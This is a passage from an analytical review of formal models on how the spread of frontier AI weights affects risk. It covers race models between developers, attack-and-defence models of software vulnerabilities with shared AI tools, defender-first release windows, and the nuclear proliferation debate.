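The number of possible AI holders is much larger, so risk may not start to fall until many more of them have the weights. Suppose 10,000 companies, governments and other groups could hold frontier weights, and ten do so now. Pairs in which only one side has the weights make up 0.2% of all pairs. With a thousand holders, they make up 18%. The share keeps rising until there are 5,000 holders, and it doesn't drop below its starting point until more than 9,990 of the 10,000 have the weights. A policy that increases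 the number of holders from ten to a few hundred, or even a few thousand, could create the dangers of the transition without spreading the weights widely enough to bring the safety expected at the end.

Even that safety depends on deterrence being almost perfect. Ten armed states form 45 armed pairs, whereas if only one of the ten is armed, there are nine mixed pairs of an armed and an unarmed state. Arming all ten is therefore safer only if an armed pair is less than a fifth as likely as a mixed pair to fight a nuclear war. With 10,000 actors, arming everyone is safer than arming ten only if an armed pair is less than about one five-hundredth as dangerous as a mixed one. Deterrence between AI holders would be hard to make that strong if victims couldn't tell who had attacked them, or if the attacker had nothing it feared to lose.

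Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, warned more generally that such models must predict how much each state's likelihood of starting a nuclear war changes as the number of nuclear powers grows, not just whether it rises or falls. They thought this was beyond most models in economics and political science. The condition for *h*(*n*) shows why the amount matters. If the number of holders doubles and each holder's hazard falls by 40%, total risk rises by 20%, but if each holder's hazard falls by 60%, total risk falls by 20%. The argument that deterrence makes holders more careful is equally consistent with both outcomes.

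Brito and Intriligator also thought that accidents and other unintended events were likely to matter more than deliberate war. Fear of retaliation does little to prevent an accident. Suppose deterrence is so effective that each holder's deliberate hazard falls with the square of the number of holders, as *c*/*n*², while its accident hazard stays at *b*. The total hazard across all *n* holders is then *c*/*n* + *bn*, which has the same form as the toy formula for domination. More holders reduce the total at first, but once deliberate attacks are rare, each new holder mainly adds accidents. The same may well be true of losing control of AI.

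### Races between developers

These models take the hazard as given or assume how it changes. Race models try to explain it, by asking how many precautions a developer takes when others might finish first. The best-known is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
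2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down.
3. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s* the AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

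The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains one point by giving up all precautions. If μ is 1, that point is worth as much as the whole range of skill, but if μ is 5, it matters much less.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The calculation is simplest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The loss comes from an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With more teams, each is less likely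 to win without lowering its safety, so it has less to lose by lowering it.

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then take risks, while strong ones can be careful. If every team's capability is public, the leading team can be safe when it is well ahead of the second, but has to take risks to stay ahead when the gap is small. Adding teams makes a small gap more likely.

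For an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (μ = 1), two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 5), two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer in only one of these cases, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to have the highest score among five teams than among two. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. They say splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't remember one another's capabilities.

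All the teams in this model are independent developers. Organisations that download finished weights don't join the race, so they don't increase *n*. The model also leaves out whatever they do with their copies, so it offers no direct evidence about open weights. Publishing weights could still affect the race indirectly, by showing rivals how capable a developer is or by helping those who are behind to catch up.

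### What rivals know, and how far apart they are

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, where two states compete and the one with the lower score can still win. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may abandon precautions to get ahead if they discover they are close. In races that are not very decisive, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. In highly decisive races with strong enmity, public knowledge can be more dangerous.

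Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But the launch of Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, made the United States speed up its own programme.

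Published weights let rivals measure a developer's progress. That could be reassuring if leads are temporary and luck plays a large part. But if self-improving AI can turn a small lead into a lasting one, which Zuckerberg thinks is possible, the race is decisive and the same openness could make it more dangerous.

Helping the weaker side catch up can also either raise or lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between the two sides raises the risk when they are bitter enemies and lowers it when they are not. Supporters of wider access could therefore argue that a desperate state that is far behind might take fewer chances if it had a better model. But the same help could start a race between two states that otherwise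 had little reason to race.

The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, although real developers run many risky experiments before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because they slow it down just as much but it controls only part of the danger. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' precautions matter equally, each chooses half as much safety as in the original model (unless the race was mild enough for complete safety).

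Another limit of the original model is that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they think it would be less bad, both may race, especially if they are almost level. Between these two cases, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will break it.

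Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a compatible result for two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. According to the economist Li Gan's summary, the firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Fear of catastrophe can therefore reduce each developer's hazard. However, neither model has more than two players, and a pause that holds when two firms can monitor each other might not hold among twenty.

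### More laboratories in recent models

Some 2026 models do vary the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed amount of resources among competing firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce, whose model concerns nuclear weapons.) With more firms, more of the resources go to speed, and a catastrophe is more likely if someone succeeds in building the AI. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

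Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

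The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the levels aren't evidence about real laboratories. The increase is more informative. In this version of the model, the total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so the extra risk comes entirely from each laboratory racing harder when it has more rivals.

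Gan also tries giving every laboratory its own fixed hazard at a given speed, so that each new one adds danger directly. This is close to the *n* × *h*(*n*) calculation, with competition determining *h*. The incentive to race is now strongest with three laboratories and weakens with four or five, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's hazard can therefore fall as more join, but not fast enough to offset the larger number, so total risk rises with every addition from one laboratory to five. He points out that this result depends on his particular numbers and doesn't have to hold in general.

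In this model, rules on speed affect risk much more than the number of competitors does. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when three laboratories race and 53% when two do, but it is 6% when three are bound by the speed limit that best serves their joint interests. If only one of the three adopts that speed, the chance is 57%, because the others slow down only part of the way.

Competition can make firms more cautious even without a rule requiring caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to deploy an AI system early or test it first. If their systems are similar, each firm can learn from what happens when the other deploys, so both may wait for the other to take the risk. But when being first brings a large advantage, similarity also makes firms more likely to rush to deploy prematurely. A firm gains most from being first if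 its rival's system also turns out to be safe, which happens more often when the systems are similar.

The result most favourable to openness is also Gan's. He considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities, so they all work from the same frontier. No laboratory can get ahead by going faster, and extra speed brings the danger closer for that laboratory as much as for everyone else, so they all slow to the pace a joint speed limit would have set. Bostrom's worry that openness makes races closer still applies if a laboratory can keep a small lead, and Gan accepts that some of the competition returns if laboratories publish late or keep some research private.

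Publishing a model's weights falls well short of this ideal. A developer can release weights months after training and keep its methods secret, so it still has strong reason to hurry. The ideal also solves only the problem of racing. In this formal model, a catastrophe can come only from the laboratories' own AI, so the calculation leaves out harm other people might do with what the laboratories publish.

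## Formal models of attack and defence with a shared AI model

Race models end when somebody builds a powerful AI. Much of the dispute about open weights concerns what happens next, when attackers and defenders can both use the same model. Most of the mathematical work on this concerns cybersecurity, where both sides search programs for flaws that would let an intruder in. Defenders try to find and repair these flaws before attackers can find and use them.

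### More searching can help attackers first and defenders later

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance between attack and defence can shift when both sides invest more, even if the ratio between their investments stays the same. The balance is therefore not a fixed property of a field, though people often describe it as one. Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border, so an invader goes round it. If both countries double their spending, the wall may cover the whole border, leaving no gap for the invader's larger army.

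Their model of software attacks works in a similar way. A program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. The defenders miss a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

A zero-day is a flaw that the attackers have found and the defenders have not. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the expected number of zero-days is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if each finds all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defenders have already found almost all the flaws the attackers find.

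AI access can be modelled by the number of searchers on each side. Suppose each searcher independently finds 10% of a program's flaws, and the searchers on each side pool what they find. With *n* searchers per side, each side misses 0.9^*n* of the flaws, and the share of all flaws that only attackers know about is (1 − 0.9^*n*) × 0.9^*n*.

| Searchers on each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Share only attackers know about |
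|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% |
| 7 | 52% | 25% |
| 22 | 90% | 9% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% |

Going from one searcher on each side to five makes the program much less safe. Going from five to thirty makes it much safer, but it takes about 22 on each side to make the program as safe as it was with one. As in Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model of nuclear weapons, a policy could spread a capability far enough to create the danger but not far enough to remove it.

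The extra searchers might be new holders of the weights, or customers who use a model through its developer. Giving the same people better tools would have a similar effect, and Garfinkel and Dafoe treat progress in automated searching as an increase in both sides' investment. In this example, therefore, the number of holders matters only because it affects how much searching is done.

Supporters of open weights expect defenders to outnumber attackers, which would help a great deal. With three defenders searching for every attacker, the share of vulnerabilities known only to attackers peaks at about 10.5%, compared with 47% when attackers outnumber defenders three to one.

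Even a small share of a program's flaws can be dangerous if attackers need only one. In a program with 100 flaws and thirty searchers on each side, attackers have about four zero-days on average and a 98% chance of having at least one. That chance falls to 40% with fifty searchers on each side and to 0.3% with a hundred. Thirty might therefore be plenty if the concern is total ordinary crime, but far too few if a single break-in could cause a catastrophe.

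The defenders' eventual advantage also depends on whether they can cover every possible line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software with missile defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of ten get through, or twenty out of a hundred. Increasing both sides' spending helps only the attacker, because the ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result for software is not evidence that spreading AI would eventually reduce biological risk.

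### When the later fall does not happen

Defenders' later advantage can shrink or disappear if patching is slow, if defenders all find the same flaws or don't share what they find, or if new flaws keep appearing.

The searcher example assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender knows about it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, and users have to install it. Suppose half of the machines running the program are still unpatched when attackers strike. A flaw that both sides know about is then half as dangerous as a zero-day, and exposure is 9.5% with one searcher on each side, 33% with five and 50% with thirty. Whenever at least half the machines are unpatched, exposure never falls as both sides add searchers. If only a fifth are unpatched, exposure does eventually fall, but it is still 22% with thirty searchers on each side.

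Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used data on real patches and exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw) to estimate this delay. They looked at flaws that became public before a patch was ready, about a fifth of the total. The share of systems that attackers could exploit through such a flaw peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. In their model, writing patches faster made little difference, because most of the delay came from installing them, but writing exploits faster made things much worse. Their data predate current AI tools, so the exact figures are out of date, but AI that writes better patches still doesn't remove delays in installing them, such as when a factory has to stop its machines first.

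When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, the defenders benefit because they can repair flaws the attackers hoped to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might produce more of this overlap than human researchers. But overlap among defenders is a problem. If thirty defenders run the same model in the same way and all find the same 10% of flaws, they know no more than one of them would. Thirty attackers with varied methods could find 96%, so 86% of all the flaws would be known only to the attackers. Copies of one model may therefore protect well against people who use that model in the same way, but badly against anyone who searches differently. Even separately trained models tend to make some of the same errors, so adding more of them may help less than this example suggests.

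A defender who works alone has the same problem. If a bank finds 10% of the flaws in a program and hears nothing from the other 29 defenders, it faces the same 86%. Sharing is easiest for a widely used product, because anyone can report a flaw to its maker, which can then send one patch to every customer. Sharing is harder for a program that the bank wrote for itself, since the other defenders have never seen it. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use doesn't help others defend against it.

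The supply of flaws may also last longer than the example assumes. Lohn and Jackson compared a simple automated method, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks, with people paid to hunt for flaws. The automated method stopped finding new flaws after a few months, but in their model the people were still finding them after ten years, and ten times as much searching found about four times as many flaws. A capable AI model may be more like the people. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that their basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns like these, but the defenders would need much more searching before it helps them.

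Companies also add new flaws whenever they update their software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of undiscovered flaws that these updates refill, and repair teams that can fix only a limited number at a time. If no new flaws arrive, faster searching eventually empties the pool. If they keep arriving, and searchers report them faster than the teams can fix them, the backlog grows and attackers have more to exploit. In Faghani's simulations, faster discovery increased the damage, and doubling repair capacity reduced it. But the model counts a flaw as dangerous only after it joins the defender's backlog, although attackers might find it first, so the model probably makes faster discovery look worse than it is.

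*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting attackers find flaws independently. In the model, attackers who exploit a flaw attract more attackers until the defender has found and patched it. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the rate at which it can patch them. In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, the defender discovers flaws at 0.25 and patches them at 0.20, and the average is 34 attacks per flaw.

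They then double the AI capability of both sides. The patching rate rises to 1.20, because the repair team has far more spare capacity once it gets ahead of new arrivals. The discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, overtaking discovery, so the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. A few flaws stay hidden from defenders for so long that they push this average up without limit, though not every flaw is attacked endlessly.

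That result depends on attackers continuing to attract others at the same rate. In a second version, where interest in a flaw fades over time, the expected number stays finite. The more useful lesson is probably that defenders are only as fast as their slowest step, so a model that speeds up a different step may help them little. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that speeding up attackers and defenders equally can increase successful attacks. Its data on open-source software, drawn from a collection of more than 4,000 flaws, show that some patches take far longer than most, and hidden or neglected flaws would do the most damage in those cases.

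### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

In these examples both sides can use the new tools. But if a developer withholds its model, some people will get something similar sooner than others. Commey, whose model of substitutes appeared earlier, divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, can try theft, distillation or a foreign model. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many lack the money or skill to do the same. Opportunistic attackers would use a dangerous model if it were easy to get, but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

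Let λ_S be the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute, and λ_D the rate for defenders. Restriction gives the adversaries more access over time than the defenders exactly when

λ_S > λ_D

The people the developer wanted to delay would then wait less, on average, than the people it wanted to protect. This formalizes Howard's complaint that restriction keeps models from the public while powerful actors get them anyway.

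Releasing a model worth *q* units of capability adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) units after time *t*. At the baseline rates λ given earlier, a one-unit model adds 0.39 units for adversaries after a year, 0.50 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunists.

Whether those numbers favour release depends on how much harm opportunists do. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. The defenders' advantage from release is then 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11. Opportunists gain nearly a whole unit, so they would cancel that advantage if they did only 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries. Even less harm would cancel it if release also carried some risk of a permanent loss.

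Restriction can also work as intended. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so releasing the model adds 0.82 for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders. This might describe an isolated terrorist group facing large software companies that can build their own tools. Adversaries may also gain more from release when they find substitutes faster, if the model is more useful to them. If their rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to the adversaries, release adds 0.68 for them and 0.61 for the defenders.

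If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another copy does nothing to that state and may leave its targets worse defended. The remaining reasons for restriction are to keep the model from opportunists and to avoid losses that nobody could reverse after publication. The same restriction can be useless against China but effective against a lone attacker, and much of the public argument about open weights goes wrong because each side has a different one of these in mind.

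### Four ways to release a model

Commey combines these effects to compare four policies. Under controlled access, the developer never publishes the weights. Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes it later with safeguards. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. He also assumes that safeguards make the model 13% less useful for defence.

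The welfare score for each policy is its benefits minus the harm and any permanent losses, with later years counting for less. The defender-first policy's score also includes a penalty for delay. All four scores are negative, so a score closer to zero is better. The table also gives harm and permanent losses alone, calculated from the same inputs, and the share of settings in which each policy has the best score.

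| Policy | Welfare score | Harm and permanent losses only | Best in the main test | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, then open | −1.067 | 1.65 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open with safeguards | −1.112 | 2.08 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 1.69 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open with few restrictions | −1.955 | 3.10 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Immediate open release with safeguards scores almost as well on welfare as the defender-first policy, and well above controlled access. But the welfare score includes ordinary benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, which Commey assumes are much larger when the weights are open. On harm and permanent losses alone, controlled access does better than either form of immediate release, and almost as well as the defender-first policy. Someone could therefore accept his whole model and support open weights for their everyday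 benefits, but still think that publishing them immediately makes serious harm more likely.

These scores come from inputs that Commey chose to illustrate the model, not from measurements. To see how much the inputs matter, he tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them, including how quickly adversaries find substitutes, how common opportunistic misuse is, and how much defenders gain from wider participation. Open weights with safeguards scored best most often, in 43.6% of the combinations. That share isn't the probability that it is the best policy, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

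The results also change a lot with the range of values he allows. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges, 18.3% in the main test and 32.3% with wide ranges. Open weights with few restrictions go from 0.5% to 6.8% to 10.6%. With wide ranges, controlled access is almost level with safeguarded open weights. A supporter of either policy could get a more favourable percentage just by choosing different ranges.

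The model does seem useful for showing which inputs affect the choice of policy. In the main test, controlled access does best in 2.5% of the settings with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries find substitutes faster. Safeguarded open weights do best in 26.8% of the settings where wider participation helps defence least and 60.4% of those where it helps most. These results concern total welfare. The model doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the analyst must set the size of each policy's permanent losses in advance.

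### How long a head start defenders need

A defender-first window helps only if defenders use it in time. In Commey's model they have to turn the model into working protection before the developer releases it publicly, and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender succeeds is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

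With his baseline rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for adversaries, a three-month window succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month window 60%, and a one-year window 70%. Even an endless window would succeed only 72% of the time, because in the other cases the adversary finds a substitute first. If defenders are slow and adversaries are quick, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it makes almost no difference. Paying engineers to test and install patches might then do more good than extending the window.

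His best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but this isn't a recommendation for real releases. He capped windows at two years, and the best length depends on the same assumed benefits and costs as the welfare scores.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study defender-first windows in more detail. They model the attacker and defender as players in a game, with a developer who decides when each gets its new model:

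1. The developer can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender first, or withhold it from both. Whoever doesn't have it uses the previous model.
2. Each round represents a week. In each round, each side attempts one step of its work on one flaw.
3. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. Better AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed, apart from shipping, which always works.
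4. After the patch ships, users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker can study the patch during this time to work out what the flaw was.
5. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch.

The developer wants to limit the damage, but each week it keeps the model from the attacker also leaves it worse off. Both sides know how the game works and choose their best strategy.

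When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model from 2026, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview but the attacker still had the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack frequency was about 0.26 and the defender's welfare improved to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that having a better model than the attacker protects the defender, and that improving the model they share does very little.

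Simple averages from their inputs help explain this. With GPT-4o, an attacker who doesn't use the shortcut of studying a patch takes about 39 weeks to find a given flaw and write an exploit. The defender takes about 35 weeks to ship a patch, and about 44 weeks in total before everyone has installed it. With Mythos Preview, the attacker takes about 7 weeks, while the defender takes 10 weeks to ship the patch and 19 in total to protect everyone. Both sides are much faster, but the attacker now has about 12 weeks to do damage instead of about 5.

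Some of that change comes from installation, which still takes nine weeks however good the AI is. But some also comes from the assumption that AI improved more at attack than at defence. Between the two models, the chance of writing an exploit in a given week rises more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rise a little more than threefold. The result therefore doesn't show that sharing a better model always helps attackers, since a new model that was mainly better at testing patches might have the opposite effect.

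Landolt and colleagues did not measure those weekly chances but took them from a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all simulated by the language model GPT-5.1. The panel looked at test results for each AI model and estimated how often it would succeed at each step. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect disagreement within the panel, giving defenders the model first was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. This offers limited reassurance, because five versions of one language model may agree with one another and all be wrong.

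For the release of Mythos Preview, their best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. This assumes two flaws to work on. With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds. The best window also depends on the developer's cost of waiting, for which they had no public data. They treat the result as support for a head start, but say the exact length shouldn't be taken literally.

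Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that those firms then disclosed more than twice as many flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access.

### Who should get access, and in what order

Both papers support giving defenders a new model before the public gets it, at least under their main assumptions. Landolt and colleagues reach this conclusion in almost every case they try, while Commey finds that any of his four policies can be best. The findings differ largely because the papers leave out different things.

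In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker can't get the new model, or anything like it, until the developer releases it. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute during a 168-day window. He also cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that leading open models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A window of five and a half months could therefore end about when a similar open model appeared anyway. The first few months would still be useful, but the developer couldn't count on all of them.

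The papers also give different reasons for ending the window. In Landolt and colleagues' paper, the only defender already has the model, so public release adds no protection. The developer releases it because waiting is expensive. Commey includes many defenders and assumes that the selected group provides only about half the reach of a public release. Some defenders outside that group might maintain a small but important program, or understand a local system that no large company has examined. Publishing eventually can therefore improve safety in his model, provided that these defenders' work outweighs the harm done by opportunists who get access at the same time.

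That last condition matters for the number of holders because a developer can run a defender-first window through controlled access, which lets defenders use the model without receiving the weights. If the developer later publishes the weights, there could be thousands of holders, and most of the new ones might never repair anything. Evidence for giving selected defenders early access is therefore not evidence for publishing the weights afterwards.

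For a model that could help many opportunists do serious harm, the two papers together suggest starting with controlled access for defenders and widening it only if that would bring in enough additional defence. The case for publishing soon is stronger if most dangerous actors already have substitutes and the excluded defenders would do a lot of good work. If defenders can't deploy protection before attackers catch up, giving them a head start achieves little, and the developer must still choose between control and release.

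Choosing the first recipients is harder in practice than in either formal model. A large software company is an obvious choice because it can protect millions of customers with one update. But a hospital running a program that its maker no longer supports won't receive that update, and may not have anyone who could use the AI model to write a fix.

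## What the spread of nuclear weapons shows

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a dangerous capability spreading among rivals. Nine states now have them, and none has used them against another nuclear state. People who want many actors to hold frontier AI weights could cite this as evidence that rivals restrain one another. Political scientists disagree about how much of the peace between these states is due to the weapons, and about whether it would last if more states had them.

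### The case for a slow spread

Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the gradual spread of these weapons would make war less likely. A country can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win, because even defeat does limited damage. Against a nuclear state, it has to be sure of destroying every warhead, since a few survivors could wreck its cities. Put as a formula, an attacker holds back when

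*q* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of punishment, *L* the loss it would bring and *G* the expected gain. If *L* is a thousand times *G*, any chance above 0.1% is enough.

Deterrence of this kind leaves a country open to attack but makes attacking it ruinous for the attacker, whereas defence makes an attack fail. Waltz thought even poor states could deter attackers this way, perhaps with ten real weapons and ten dummies. He noted that more than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he expected rulers to protect such cities because they want a country left to rule.

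Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And it must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use.

His optimism had limits that matter for AI. He defended only a slow spread, like the one that had produced seven nuclear states in 35 years, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. He also attributed the long peace partly to there being only two superpowers. He thought that with several great powers, it is harder to tell who threatens whom and who will respond. He accepted new nuclear states partly because they would be too weak to change the balance between the two superpowers. Some supporters of open weights, by contrast, want many equal rivals.

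### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan replied in "More Will Be Worse", his chapter of a later book he wrote with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He objected that a state's interest in handling its weapons carefully doesn't guarantee that it will, because the military organisations that handle the weapons have their own habits, biases and rivalries.

Before deterrence is in place, a state may attack a rival that is still building its arsenal. Senior American officers repeatedly favoured this. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a report that leaned towards deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough bombs to threaten the United States. Eisenhower rejected such plans, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined, starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.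 Where the army controls the government, there may be no civilian leader to reject such plans.

Organisations also fail to protect their own forces. The US Navy's leaders did not want the submarine missiles that became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. The Soviet Navy put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor near a secret undersea cable, which helped an American submarine crew find and tap the cable. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s.

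Sagan's most worrying examples are accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, a radar operator loaded a test tape, and the control room believed a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. The officers there realized the mistake only after no explosion occurred.

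Waltz could fairly reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear war. But Sagan found them in a country with a professional military and strong civilian control, so states that are weaker in these respects may well do worse. His cases don't show how often such failures occur, and without that rate nobody can tell whether growing caution outweighs the accidents that each new nuclear state adds. Brito and Intriligator raised the same difficulty about formal models.

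### Counting conflicts between pairs of states

Statistical studies try to measure the effect by observing pairs of states year by year, so India and Pakistan in 1995 are one observation and the same pair in 1996 is another. For each observation, researchers record whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons, and whether the two fought. They estimate how the chance of conflict varies with nuclear status, allowing for other differences between pairs, such as distance or military strength.

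*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war between two states fell steeply when both had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were both more likely when only one did. This matches Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model, where the danger comes from pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found no significant reduction in war between two nuclear states. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but a computational error had inflated that figure. Bell and Miller used statistical methods better suited to the data and controlled for previous conflict. This control matters because some pairs of states are less likely to fight than others long before they get nuclear weapons. Britain and France, for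 example, were unlikely to fight each other anyway, so their peace is poor evidence of deterrence.

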